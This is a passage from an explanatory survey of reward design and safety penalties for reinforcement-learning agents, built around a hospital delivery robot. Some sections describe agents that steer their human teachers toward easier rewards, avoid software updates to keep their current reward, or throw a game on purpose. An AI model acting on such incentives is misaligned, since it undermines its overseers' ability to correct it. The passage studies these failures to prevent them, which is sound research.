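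In one test, ColBench, the smaller model had to write a program from an incomplete description by questioning a simulated user. A model trained under this supervision succeeded on 60% of tasks, compared with 44% for the strongest earlier method. The gain doesn't show that revising rewards during training is useful, because the coding agent never used its controls over the rewards in the two ColBench runs for which Cai and colleagues published a detailed record.

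The researchers limited what the coding agent could change. A program rejected any setting outside a fixed range and allowed harder tasks only once the model was succeeding at least 80% of the time. The second rule blocked four changes. These limits can stop extreme changes, but a change within the permitted range can still be harmful.

### When the agent can influence its next reward

Revising a reward function is harder if the agent can influence the revision. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward while trying to maximise it. Such an agent may gain by steering the people who teach it towards a reward that is easier to earn.

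In one example, a child can ask only one of their parents whether to become a banker or a doctor, and the answer becomes the child's reward function. Reward is easier to earn as a banker, so the banker's reward function gives 10 points and the doctor's gives 1. Whether this is a fair way to learn depends on what the parents would say.

| What the parents would say | Influenceable | Riggable |
|---|---|---|
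| They agree, and both answers are equally likely | No | No |
| Each parent's answer is an independent coin toss | Yes | No |
| The mother says banker and the father says doctor | Yes | Yes |

A learning process is *riggable* if the agent's choices can change the reward function it should expect to end up with. In the last row, a child who knows what each parent will say can choose banker by asking the mother. Armstrong and colleagues define the opposite, an unriggable process, as one in which the sum

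Σ P(h | π) e(h)

is the same for every policy π, from any point in the run. Here h is a complete history of what the agent did and observed, and e(h) is the average of the reward functions it might end up with after that history, weighted by their probabilities.

A process is *influenceable* if the reward depends on more than facts about the environment. In an uninfluenceable process, each possible environment μ fixes the probability of each reward function R, and the agent's history is only evidence about which environment it is in:

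P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

When the parents agree, the child discovers what both of them think. When their answers are independent coin tosses, the child has a 50% chance of hearing "banker" whichever parent it asks, so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, because the mother's toss may give "banker" and the father's "doctor", and then the right career depends on whom the child asks rather than on a fixed fact about the family.

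An agent can exploit an influenceable process even when it is unriggable. In one example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns 1 point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it earns the point if the other side wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is 50% either way, which makes the process unriggable. The agent still benefits from swapping, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

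Riggable learning can even lead an agent to accept a loss under every reward function it might have. Suppose the child loses 2 points by asking the mother. A banker's score then falls from 10 to 8 and a doctor's from 1 to −1, so asking her is worse in either career. The child should still ask her, because this leads to a banker's 8 points, whereas asking the father leads to a doctor's 1.

A hospital that revises its robot's penalties according to nurses' complaints could give the robot an incentive to influence those revisions. If the day nurses object to fast driving and the night nurses don't, the robot would keep a more lenient reward by working mostly at night. This incentive exists only if the robot's choices affect the revision and its return includes rewards earned afterwards. An agent trained separately on each fixed version of the reward has no such incentive, provided its return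 stops before the next version begins.

Armstrong and colleagues present a "counterfactual" method for making any learning process uninfluenceable. In the child's case, a simple remedy would be to decide beforehand that only the mother's answer counts, whichever parent the child asks. The hospital could likewise choose in advance which nurses will give feedback, regardless of where the robot works. This would remove only part of the incentive, because the robot might still influence those nurses' opinions.

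### An agent with no reason to resist an update

An agent may also have a reason to prevent a revision. Suppose the hospital robot, with no collision penalty, expects 6 points for each of its next 100 trips. Staff plan to add a penalty that will make it take the safe route for 1 point a trip. If the robot's return covers all 100 trips, the update will cut its expected total from 600 points to 100. A robot that understands this has a reason to avoid the update if it can, perhaps by staying away from the dock where staff install new software.

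Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, designed an agent to reduce this incentive. (A utility function scores outcomes, as a reward function does.) People can change the agent's utility function through a dedicated input terminal, either to close a loophole or to give it a new goal. A safety layer compensates the agent for the change by adding

expected return under the old function − expected return under the new function

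For the hospital robot, the added term is 600 − 100 = 500 points. The robot then expects 600 points whether or not staff install the update, so it gains nothing by avoiding the dock. If an update made rewards easier to earn, the added term would be negative, so the robot would have no reason to provoke the update either.

Holtman proved safety properties for this design in a mathematical model, and claimed that it partially, and sometimes fully, suppresses the incentive to manipulate updates. The compensation depends on estimates of future return. If the robot's estimate for the new function is 50 points too high, the compensation will be 50 points too small, and the robot will still score slightly higher by avoiding the update. An agent that is indifferent to updates also has no reason to keep the terminal working, so people have to maintain and protect it.

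### Recording each change

After several revisions, a team may no longer know why a penalty exists or whether it is safe to remove. As a remedy, *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document that designers keep updating after they deploy a system. A Reward Report describes what the system optimises, the assumptions behind that choice, and how and why the designers have changed it. The researchers wrote examples for a chatbot, a game player, a film recommender and a traffic-control project.

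An entry for the hospital robot might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Collision penalty raised from 200 to 400 points |
| Reason | In the second building, a penalty of 200 sent the robot through the busy corridor |
| Test | The robot took the safe route in simulations of both buildings |
| Possible harm | Medicines may arrive later |
| Next review | When either building changes its routes, or after any collision |

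Such an entry gives nurses and patients something specific to question. They might point out that late medicines are also dangerous, or that the simulation had no wheelchairs. For a learned correction, the entry could include the comparisons it was learned from and sample runs from before and after the repair, since readers could tell little from the neural network itself.

The training record that Cai and colleagues published shows why the reasons need checking too. It lists 15 changes to settings, two of which caused measurable harm, and three explanations that the coding agent later withdrew. In one case, the coding agent made the simulated user volunteer information more often. One measure of success rose, and by that measure alone the change would have looked like an improvement. But the model was supposed to learn to ask questions, and its rate of asking them fell from 40% to 26%. The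 coding agent reversed the change.

Reversing a change can also help show whether it caused an effect. When the coding agent cut the limit on conversations from ten turns to six, the average programming-test score fell by about 25 percentage points, and restoring the limit raised it by about 18. The fall and recovery together are stronger evidence that the limit affected the score than the fall alone, although other parts of the training were changing at the same time. If a robot already works among patients, designers should try such reversals in a simulator, because restoring a faulty reward could lead the robot to injure someone.

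## How large should a penalty be?

The hospital robot's short route saves 5 minutes, which is worth 5 points. With a collision penalty of C points, the robot takes the short route whenever the chance of a collision is below 5 / C. Every penalty sets some level of risk that the robot will take, even if the designer hasn't calculated it.

| Collision penalty C | Collision chance the robot accepts to save 5 minutes |
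|---|---|
| 50 | up to 10% |
| 100 | up to 5% |
| 200 | up to 2.5% |
| 500 | up to 1% |
| 5,000 | up to 0.1% |

Because the robot loses a point a minute, a penalty of C also makes one collision as bad as C minutes of delay. If C is 200, hitting a patient counts the same as delivering medicines 3 hours and 20 minutes late.

Knox and colleagues' risk-tolerance check applies this calculation to existing driving rewards. A designer can also work backwards, from an acceptable risk to a penalty. Suppose the robot makes 20 deliveries a day, or 7,300 a year, and the hospital will tolerate one collision a year. To rule out every shortcut that saves 5 minutes but has a collision risk above 1 in 7,300, the penalty must be at least 5 × 7,300 = 36,500.

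This penalty could stop the robot from working at all. Suppose the long route has a collision risk of 1 in 10,000, and staying at the dock scores 0. The long route then scores 1 − 36,500 / 10,000 = −2.65, so the robot stays at the dock. Yet a year of deliveries by the long route would cause only 0.73 collisions on average, which meets the hospital's standard. The penalty determines how many points the robot must gain to justify a given risk, and the long route gains only 1 point over staying at the dock.

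A penalty weight that is too low can lead the agent to neglect a constraint, while one that is too high can make training numerically unstable, according to *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025). Researchers often pick values by hand. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used penalties of 1 and 1,000 for the penalised agents in its comparison.

### The smallest sufficient penalty

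Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, looked for a penalty that a program could derive from the environment. In their setting, every run ends either safely or in an unsafe state, such as a collision, and there is no discounting. They call a policy safe if no other policy has a lower chance of ending in an unsafe state. Their *minmax penalty* is the following reward for entering one:

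R_unsafe = min{R_min, (R_min − R_max) × D / K}

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards for a single step. D, the diameter, is the longest average time any policy takes to end a run, from any starting state. K, the controllability, measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. For each pair of policies, one finds the state where their chances of ending safely differ most. K is the smallest of these differences across all pairs.

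Over D steps, a risky policy can gain at most (R_max − R_min) × D more task reward than a safe one. If it raises the chance of an unsafe ending by at least K, a penalty equal to that gain divided by K is enough to cancel the advantage. Nangue Tasse and colleagues proved that giving unsafe endings any reward below R_unsafe makes the best policy a safe one, for any task rewards within their range.

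In the smallest example, an agent loses 1 point per step and can end the run unsafely in one step or safely in two. If the penalty for the unsafe ending is 1 point, the same as for any other step, the agent chooses that ending. If the penalty is more than 2 points, the agent takes the safe path. The formula also gives a threshold of 2, because the rewards range from −1 to 0, D is 2 and K is 1.

For the hospital robot, the formula gives a much larger penalty than necessary. In this example, each minute is a step and a collision ends the run. An ordinary minute scores −1 and the minute of delivery scores 9, so the range is 10 points. The longer route takes 9 minutes, and the two routes differ in safety by 5 percentage points, so K is 0.05. The formula gives a penalty of 10 × 9 / 0.05 = 1,800, although 100 would be enough. If there were another 9-minute route with a collision risk of 1 in 100,000,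 K would fall to 0.00001 and the formula would give 9 million. With a penalty of 100, the robot would still choose the safest of the three routes.

These examples show that a penalty smaller than the minmax penalty can work, although Nangue Tasse and colleagues also claim that any smaller penalty would fail. The minmax penalty is therefore better understood as a sufficient penalty than as the smallest one.

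Calculating D and K exactly would require examining every policy, so the researchers had the agent estimate the penalty as it learned. The agent tracks the highest and lowest returns it expects from any state and uses the difference as its penalty for entering an unsafe one. This estimate leaves out K, but in a more random environment, accidents lower the agent's lowest expected return, which raises the penalty.

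The researchers first tested the estimated penalty in a small grid with lava, where a random move replaced the agent's chosen one a quarter of the time, and compared it with fixed penalties of up to 5 points. Small fixed penalties led the agent into the lava and large ones slowed its learning, while the estimated penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. When the researchers made the moves more random, the estimated penalty grew, but the agent still fell in more often because it started right beside the lava.

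A harder test used a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles, with any collision ending the run. An ordinary training method and two methods with a cost limit of zero learned fast, risky routes and kept colliding. The agent with the estimated penalty collided much less often. It got lower returns, partly because the reward function gave reward for moving towards the goal and the safer paths were less direct.

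The estimated penalty starts at zero, so the agent must have accidents before the penalty is large enough to deter them, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a hospital ward. The method also covers only harms that end the run, and treats them all as equally bad. The researchers acknowledge that breaking a vase should count for less than hitting a baby, and suggest scaling the penalty to the severity of the harm.

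*Viability of Future Actions* (2025) proves a related result for designers who can accept some risk. For any risk level above zero, there is a finite penalty beyond which the best policy keeps the risk below that level. The theorem doesn't give the size of the penalty.

### Weights derived from the available choices

Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, keep the task and the ethical requirement as separate rewards and then combine them:

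R = R_task + w × R_ethical

The aim is to choose a weight w so that every policy that maximises R also maximises the ethical reward. According to *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), the researchers use the smallest such weight to interfere as little as possible with the agent's learning.

To find it, a program first works out which policies are best for at least one value of w. Suppose the hospital robot can also drive through the busy corridor more slowly, which takes 6 minutes and has a 1% chance of a collision.

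| Option | Task score | Collision chance | Best if the penalty is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor at full speed | 6 | 5% | below 50 |
| Corridor at reduced speed | 4 | 1% | between 50 and 300 |
| Long route | 1 | 0% | above 300 |

If the ethical requirement is to avoid collisions entirely, the penalty has to be just above 300. A penalty of 200 was enough when the robot had only two choices, but now it makes the robot slow down in the corridor, where it hits someone on one trip in a hundred. The robot's new ability made the old penalty too small, even though nobody changed the reward or the building. Designers would have to repeat the calculation whenever an agent gains a new ability or permission.

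*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2023) extended the approach to several agents that learn in the same environment. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) describes another extension, which ranks several values. The agent maximises the reward for the highest-ranked value first, then the next, and its own achievement is never ranked first.

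### Restraining bolts

Many workplaces have rules that sometimes conflict. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) adapts the same calculation to rules ranked by priority. A *restraining bolt* is a set of rules in formal logic, each with a point value.

The original restraining bolts gave points for satisfying a rule. This can teach an agent to prolong its run, because it earns points even when it has no opportunity to break the rule. The version for social and legal norms subtracts points for violations instead. A small program tracks each rule, so a rule can depend on earlier events, such as whether the agent reached a place before a deadline.

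The designer ranks the rules, and the program calculates the smallest penalties that enforce the ranking. The best policy then violates the first rule as few times as possible. Among the policies that do this, it violates the second rule as few times as possible, and so on, with the task last.

Neufeld and colleagues tested this on a simulated merchant who gathers wood and ore to sell at a market. Its rules were to reach the market before sunset and to stay out of areas where bandits attack, but it had to cross one of these areas to get there. With only the rule about bandits, it circled near its home until the run ended. With both rules, it crossed that area but kept out of another one, even though the more dangerous path had more to collect.

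The calculated penalties were 15.5 points for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The deadline is the more important rule but has the smaller penalty, probably because the merchant also earns rewards at the market and so needs less pressure to go there. In another test, the researchers forced the merchant to keep moving towards the market, and the penalty for entering a dangerous area was only 2.9. Readers can't judge the importance of these rules from the size of their penalties, so a hospital that publishes its robot's penalties should also publish the order of priorities.

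Because the agent learns the consequences of each rule separately, designers can suspend a rule without retraining the agent, although they may have to recalculate the weights. For example, the ward that began taking patients who need quiet could switch off the rule about beeping. The main drawback is the amount of computation. Calculating the first pair of penalties, for two rules on a small map, took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory.

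Strict priorities also cause trouble when no action is completely safe. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, give the example of a self-driving car whose first rule is to avoid collisions. The car stays in the garage, because every trip carries some risk. They replaced the calculation with a search that trains agents under many combinations of penalties and keeps the combination with the best overall score:

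score = (average return / highest possible return) + Σ b^rank × compliance

Compliance is 1 if the agent never breaks the rule and approaches 0 as violations increase. With b = 10, a rule counts ten times as much as a rule one rank below it. This lets a large improvement on a minor rule outweigh a slight worsening on a major one, which could not happen under strict priorities.

The researchers tested the search in the arcade game Pac-Man, with 100 combinations of penalties for each set of rules. When the only rule was never to eat ghosts, the search selected a penalty of 1,637 points, about eight times the 200 points earned by eating a ghost. With one learning method, ghosts eaten per game fell from about 3.7 to 0.009, and the average score fell from 1,490 to 869. Both levelled off once the penalty was large enough, so setting it higher than necessary did little harm.

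Setting a penalty too high did more harm when two rules conflicted. In one test, Pac-Man was penalised for eating ghosts, but a more important rule required it to eat one early in the game. When the penalty was too high, Pac-Man broke the more important rule more often. When rules conflict, then, a designer can't assume that a higher penalty is safer.

### Letting a cost limit set the weight

The hospital may know how many collisions it can tolerate but not how many points a collision should cost. A *constrained decision process* uses the tolerated number directly. It measures harm as a cost, separate from the reward, and the aim is to

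maximise E[task return] subject to E[cost] ≤ d

where E means the average over many runs and d is the cost limit. A common way to solve the problem is to train with a penalty weight λ, called the *multiplier*, and adjust it after each round of training:

λ ← λ + η × (measured cost − d)

The penalty weight λ rises if the agent causes more harm than the limit allows, and falls if it causes less. The step size η determines how fast λ changes. The program never lets λ fall below zero and usually sets a maximum as well.

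Suppose the hospital sets a limit of 0.01 collisions per delivery and the step size is 1,000. Suppose also, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the robot finds the best route for each weight and the program has the exact collision rate.

| Round | Weight λ | Route | Collisions per delivery | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | short | 0.05 | +40 |
| 2 | 40 | short | 0.05 | +40 |
| 3 | 80 | short | 0.05 | +40 |
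| 4 | 120 | long | 0 | −10 |
| 5 | 110 | long | 0 | −10 |
| 6 | 100 | tie (take it as long) | 0 | −10 |
| 7 | 90 | short | 0.05 | +40 |
| 8 | 130 | long | 0 | −10 |

From round 7 onwards, the robot repeats a five-round cycle in which it takes the short route once and the long route four times. It therefore takes the short route 20% of the time, which is the best mix under this limit. The weight keeps returning to 100, the value at which the two routes score equally, even though nobody calculated it.

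But no single policy in the table meets the limit exactly. If the engineers stop training after round 7 and install the latest policy, the robot will hit someone on one delivery in twenty, five times the limit, and if they stop a round later, it will never use the corridor. A smaller step size keeps the weight closer to 100, but the policies still alternate. Choosing the route at random would produce the right mix but could be hard to explain to a patient the robot hits.

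With a collision limit of zero, the penalty weight would rise until the robot changed route, then stay at that level because a collision rate of zero would leave it unchanged. If every route carried some risk, the weight would keep rising to its maximum. By then the robot would probably have stopped making deliveries, if it was free to stop.

Real collision rates also have to be measured. A robot that meets the 1% limit exactly has about a 37% chance of completing 100 deliveries without a collision. After such a run, the weight would fall as though the robot were being too careful. For a limit of one collision in 7,300 deliveries, a useful estimate would need tens of thousands of simulated deliveries in each round. *ROSARL* also showed, in its obstacle test, that methods with a cost limit can miss that limit badly, although the paper was promoting a rival method.

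### Average harm and the worst runs

An agent can stay within a limit on average harm while causing most of its harm in a few bad runs. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) tested how much this matters in Craftax, a survival game. In one test, the agent could get food easily by killing harmless creatures, or more slowly by farming.

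They compared a fixed penalty and a multiplier with a third method, which gives each game a budget of permitted kills. For a game with R points of task reward and v kills, an agent with a budget of one kill maximises

g(v) × R − v

where g(v) is close to 1 while the agent is within its budget and close to 0 afterwards. A second kill therefore wipes out nearly all the points from that game, however well the agent behaves in other games. The agent also receives its running totals, because it needs to know whether it has used up its budget.

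| Training method | Average score | Games with more than one kill | Average kills in the worst tenth of games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |
| Multiplier, with a limit of 0.5 kills on average | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Budget of one kill per game | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |

An agent with no penalty scored about 37, while methods that nearly eliminated killing scored about 31. Singh and colleagues also gave the running totals to agents with a fixed penalty, but this did not reduce kills in their worst games. The improvement therefore seems to come from what the budget agent maximises, not from the extra information.

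The fixed penalty in the table unsurprisingly did poorly, because it took away only 1 point per kill, while a kill was worth about 2.5 points to the agent. The comparison with the multiplier is fairer because the two average scores are almost equal. The difference in that comparison is small, and the multiplier's limit never prohibited two kills in the same game.

In a second test, the agent could cut eight units of wood per game without breaking the rule. At similar scores, the budget agent exceeded that limit by more than one unit in 10% of games, compared with 55% for the multiplier agent. This gap is much larger than in the first test, but the evidence is weaker because one training run collapsed. Each agent had only three training runs, and all the tests used one game.

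Singh and colleagues argue that designers should limit harm in each run, because good conduct in one run can't make up for harm in another. But in their own experiments, the budget agent killed creatures at about the same overall rate as the multiplier agent, and only spread the kills more evenly over its games. If every collision in a hospital injures a different patient, spreading the same number of collisions over more days doesn't reduce the harm. A limit per run is more valuable when repeated harm is worse than the same harm spread out, for example when a robot bumps one frail patient several times. For costs such as battery use, the researchers agree that an average limit is enough.

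### Giving bad outcomes more weight

The average for the worst tenth of games is an example of *conditional value at risk*, the average outcome in the worst share α of cases. Singh and colleagues used it only to evaluate agents, but a designer can also train an agent to maximise the conditional value at risk of its return. This objective counts only the worst runs, so the agent learns to improve those rather than its good ones.

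With a collision penalty of 60, the hospital robot's short route scores 6 on 95% of trips and 6 − 60 = −54 on the other 5%. Its average is 3, so a robot that maximises the average chooses it over the long route, which always scores 1. A robot that maximises the average of only its worst outcomes switches to the long route once that share of outcomes is small enough.

| Share of outcomes that counts (α) | Short route | Long route | Route with the higher score |
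|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3 | 1 | short |
| Worst 50% | 0 | 1 | long |
| Worst 10% | −24 | 1 | long |
| Worst 5% | −54 | 1 | long |

As long as α is at least as large as the chance of a collision, the short route scores 6 − 0.05C / α, which has the same effect as dividing the penalty by α. When α is 5%, the robot behaves as if a 60-point penalty were 1,200 points. The designer still has to choose how much risk to accept, but now does so by setting both the penalty and α. With a penalty of 60 and α at 5%, the robot accepts a collision chance of up to about 1 in 240 to save 5 minutes, compared with 1 in 12 if it maximised the average score.

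This measure gives the same score to any collision risk of 5% or more, because the worst 5% of trips are then all collisions. A corridor with a 5% risk and one with a 50% risk would both score −54, so a robot choosing between only these two would have no reason to prefer the safer one.

Poor results on the task also count as bad outcomes. Suppose the lift on the long route breaks down on 5% of trips, and those deliveries take 70 minutes. The worst 5% of trips on the long route score 10 − 70 = −60, lower than the −54 for a collision. The robot would therefore use the busy corridor to avoid being late. If the hospital mainly cares about injuries, it should apply the measure to the number of collisions, as Singh and colleagues did with kills.

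### How people judge risk

*Prospect theory* describes how people tend to judge gambles. They compare outcomes with a reference point, give losses more weight than gains of the same size, and treat rare events as more likely than they are. Prashanth, Jie and colleagues (2015), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning*, brought the theory into reinforcement learning and tried it on traffic lights. For a gamble with one possible gain and one possible loss, the value is

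w⁺(chance of gain) × u⁺(gain) − w⁻(chance of loss) × u⁻(loss)

The u functions convert points into how good or bad an outcome feels, and the w functions convert probabilities into the weight people give them. *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation* (2021) points out that the ordinary average is a special case in which these functions distort neither points nor probabilities.

Suppose someone counts losses double, treats a 5% chance as 10% and treats a 95% chance as 90%. With a collision penalty of 60, they value the short route at 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 2 × 54 = −5.4 and the long route still at 1, so they choose the long route. A robot that maximises the average return chooses the short route.

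This difference matters when designers infer a penalty from people's choices. In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied robots that move among people, where collisions are rare but serious. They compared two programs that learn a reward function from people's preferences. One was based on the assumption that people judge uncertain outcomes by their average value, and the other on the assumption that they follow prospect theory. In preliminary experiments, when the preferences came from risk-sensitive users, the second program learned rewards that led to substantially better choices.

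The hospital robot example shows how the first assumption goes wrong. Suppose the same person thinks the penalty for a collision should be 30 points. To them, the short route is worth 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 2 × 24 = 0.6, so they choose the long route. A program designed on the assumption that they are averaging will calculate that the penalty must exceed 100, more than three times their own figure. That penalty reproduces their choice in this corridor, but may be badly wrong where the odds are different.

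Training a robot to judge risk as people do is more questionable. People tend to play safe when they stand to gain and take chances when they stand to lose. A robot with the same habit could become reckless when it was already late and every route scored below zero. A robot that gives extra weight to rare events also gives it to rare good ones. In a small test in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent trained on prospect-theory value took more risk to reach a rare, large reward than an agent trained on a different risk-sensitive measure.

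Designers also have to decide whether the extra weight people give to rare harms is a mistake. If patients avoid the robot's corridor because they think collisions happen on one trip in ten, when the true rate is one in twenty, telling them the true rate may change their minds, and the penalty should reflect their corrected view. If they know the true rate and still object, their objection is a preference about risk, and a penalty based on average harm alone would override it.

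## Can a penalty cover harms that nobody listed?

The hospital robot can still park across a fire door without being penalised, because nobody listed that harm. Designers can't list every harm, so researchers have looked for penalties that cover whole classes of change. Some methods make the agent cautious about anything its designers never tested, while others penalise it for removing options, either its own or other people's.

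### Caution in unfamiliar places

Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence of what its designers want, and relies on that reward only in the situations they had in mind. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) describe an engineer, Alice, whose robot has to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests it only on dirt and grass. If the robot later meets lava, her reward won't assign it a sensible value, and the robot may drive straight in.

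The method estimates which rewards Alice might have meant, using the same model of a designer as He and Dragan's search program. Each run has a list of feature counts φ, such as the number of grass squares it crosses, and a reward is a list of weights w, the points for each feature. If Alice wrote the weights w̃ for the training environment, the probability that she really wanted w is

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

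Here φ̃ contains the average feature counts of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training, β measures how reliable Alice is, and P(w) is how plausible w was beforehand. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over all the rewards she could have written. Dividing by Z(w) stops a candidate from looking plausible merely because it gives every behaviour a high score.

No training run crosses lava, so the lava count is always zero and the weight on lava drops out of the formula. A candidate reward that subtracts 100 points for lava is therefore as plausible after the inference as before, and the robot remains completely unsure about lava even though it is now fairly sure about grass.

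It then has to act on that uncertainty. Suppose the hospital robot moves to a building where the 4-minute route crosses 3 metres of wet floor, which the robot never encountered in training. This route scores 6 before counting the wet floor, and a dry route scores 1. The robot has three equally plausible values for a metre of wet floor.

| Points per metre of wet floor | Wet route | Dry route |
|---|---|---|
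| −5 | −9 | 1 |
| 0 | 6 | 1 |
| +5 | 21 | 1 |
| Average | 6 | 1 |
| Worst case | −9 | 1 |

A robot that maximises average reward takes the wet route, as it would if it had no doubts about the reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had their robot choose the route with the best worst case, which here is the dry one. The worst case depends on where zero reward is set, so this rule needs a reference point. In their comparison, the average behaviour from training worked best.

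The experiments used Lavaland, a grid whose training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. Lava appeared only in the test maps, where it covered 5% of the squares. In the simpler tests, the robot's sensors identified each kind of terrain. In the harder ones, the robot received 50 numbers for each square, and Alice's reward came either from a formula fitted to those numbers or from a program that sorted squares into dirt, grass and target. The cautious robot entered lava in a smaller share of runs than a robot that took the reward literally. Both did worse with the sorting program, which could mistake lava for the target.

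Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the same caution would make a robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as unfamiliar lava, and they suggest that the robot should ask the designer. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas make a similar objection to strict worst-case rules in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*. They argue that an agent with dozens of objectives to protect would usually do nothing, because almost any action is bad for at least one of them.

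Computation is another obstacle, as it is for He and Dragan's search. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy to perform well under the worst of the rewards that have a chosen correlation with the one the designer wrote. The designer must specify that correlation in advance, and finding rewards that match it becomes hard when the environment has very many states and actions.

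*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) points out that inverse reward design also assumes the reward was right in the training environment. If the hospital robot blocked a fire door in its training building and the designers kept the reward, the method would treat this as evidence that they didn't mind the door being blocked.

### Penalising lost possibilities

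An *impact penalty* doesn't depend on guessing what the designers meant. It measures how far the agent has moved the environment from some *baseline* state b, and subtracts that from the task reward:

R(s, a) − β × d(s′; b)

Here d measures how far the new state s′ is from the baseline, and β is now the penalty weight. A penalty, unlike a ban, still lets the agent make changes that the task requires. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a robot that should break eggs for an omelette but shouldn't break a vase to save a few steps. A suitable weight is larger than the gain from the shortcut and smaller than the reward for the omelette.

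One simple measure asks only whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. This treats every irreversible change alike, so an agent that has already broken one vase loses nothing more by breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability* instead, which counts how many states the agent has put out of reach:

d(s; b) = (1 / number of states) × Σ max(reach(b, x) − reach(s, x), 0)

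The sum runs over every possible state x. In the simplest version, reach(s, x) is the agent's highest achievable probability of ever getting from s to x. Another version discounts by the number of steps, so the agent also loses points for making a state slower to reach.

Suppose a robot can stand on any of three squares in a room with two vases, each intact or broken. The room has 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible states, and the robot can reach all of them while both vases are intact. The table compares the room with an undisturbed one.

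| Vases broken | States still reachable | Deviation if only the way back counts | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |

Breaking the second vase now adds to the penalty, but only half as much as breaking the first. In a room with a hundred vases, breaking the first would still add 0.5, and breaking all of them would bring the total to just under 1. The measure counts states, and people don't value vases that way. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people care about, perhaps learned from human feedback, but then somebody again has to say what matters.

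### Attainable utility

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the list of states with a set of other goals that the agent might have had. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, penalises any action that changes how well the agent could pursue those goals:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing)

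Qᵢ(s, a) is the best return the agent could get on auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued only that goal. The penalty compares this with the best return it could get if it did nothing for one step instead. Dividing by the total keeps the penalty on the same scale, whatever units the auxiliary goals use.

In a small example, a robot in a grid has a crate in its way. It has three auxiliary goals, each worth 1 point on completion, and the discount factor is 0.996. The table shows how many steps each goal would take after each choice, and what the goal would then be worth.

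| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Step round the crate | Push the crate into a corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the door | 3 steps, 0.988 | 2 steps, 0.992 | 2 steps, 0.992 |
| Reach the window | 4 steps, 0.984 | 5 steps, 0.980 | 5 steps, 0.980 |
| Put the crate on a mark | 6 steps, 0.976 | 5 steps, 0.980 | never, 0 |
| Total change | 0 | 0.012 | 0.984 |
| Change divided by 2.948 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.334 |

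The robot can't pull a crate out of a corner, so pushing it there ends any chance of the third goal and draws a penalty about 83 times as large as an ordinary step does. With a low discount factor, each step towards or away from a goal changes that goal's value a lot, so the agent loses many points just for moving.

Turner and colleagues gave their agents random auxiliary goals, and the agents still avoided damage that none of these goals described. The researchers attribute this to how goals depend on one another. Spilling paint on a factory floor interferes with almost anything one might want to do there, so an agent that protects a few arbitrary goals tends to protect the right one too. The researchers normally used 30 random goals, but five were enough in one test.

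In these tests, the penalty weight λ has an upper limit of 1. Reaching the target earns 1 point and ends the run, so the agent can get no further value from any auxiliary goal. The unscaled penalty then equals the total it is divided by, which makes the weighted penalty λ and the net reward for finishing 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, that reward is negative and the agent never finishes. Turner and colleagues used λ = 0.67.

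### What to compare the present with

The obvious baseline is the agent's starting state, but a penalty with this baseline also gives the agent a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause, as with the robot that would move back the chairs a nurse had moved. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carried a dish towards a hungry customer and the agent could reach its own target just as quickly without touching the dish. With the starting state as the baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility penalties both led the agent to take the dish off the belt, because some states would become permanently unreachable once the customer had eaten it.

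The next candidate is the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. However, this *inaction baseline* can lead the agent to undo its own good work. In another test, the agent earned 50 points for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the intact vase counted as a deviation for the rest of the run. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent saved the vase, collected the points and then put the vase back on the belt.

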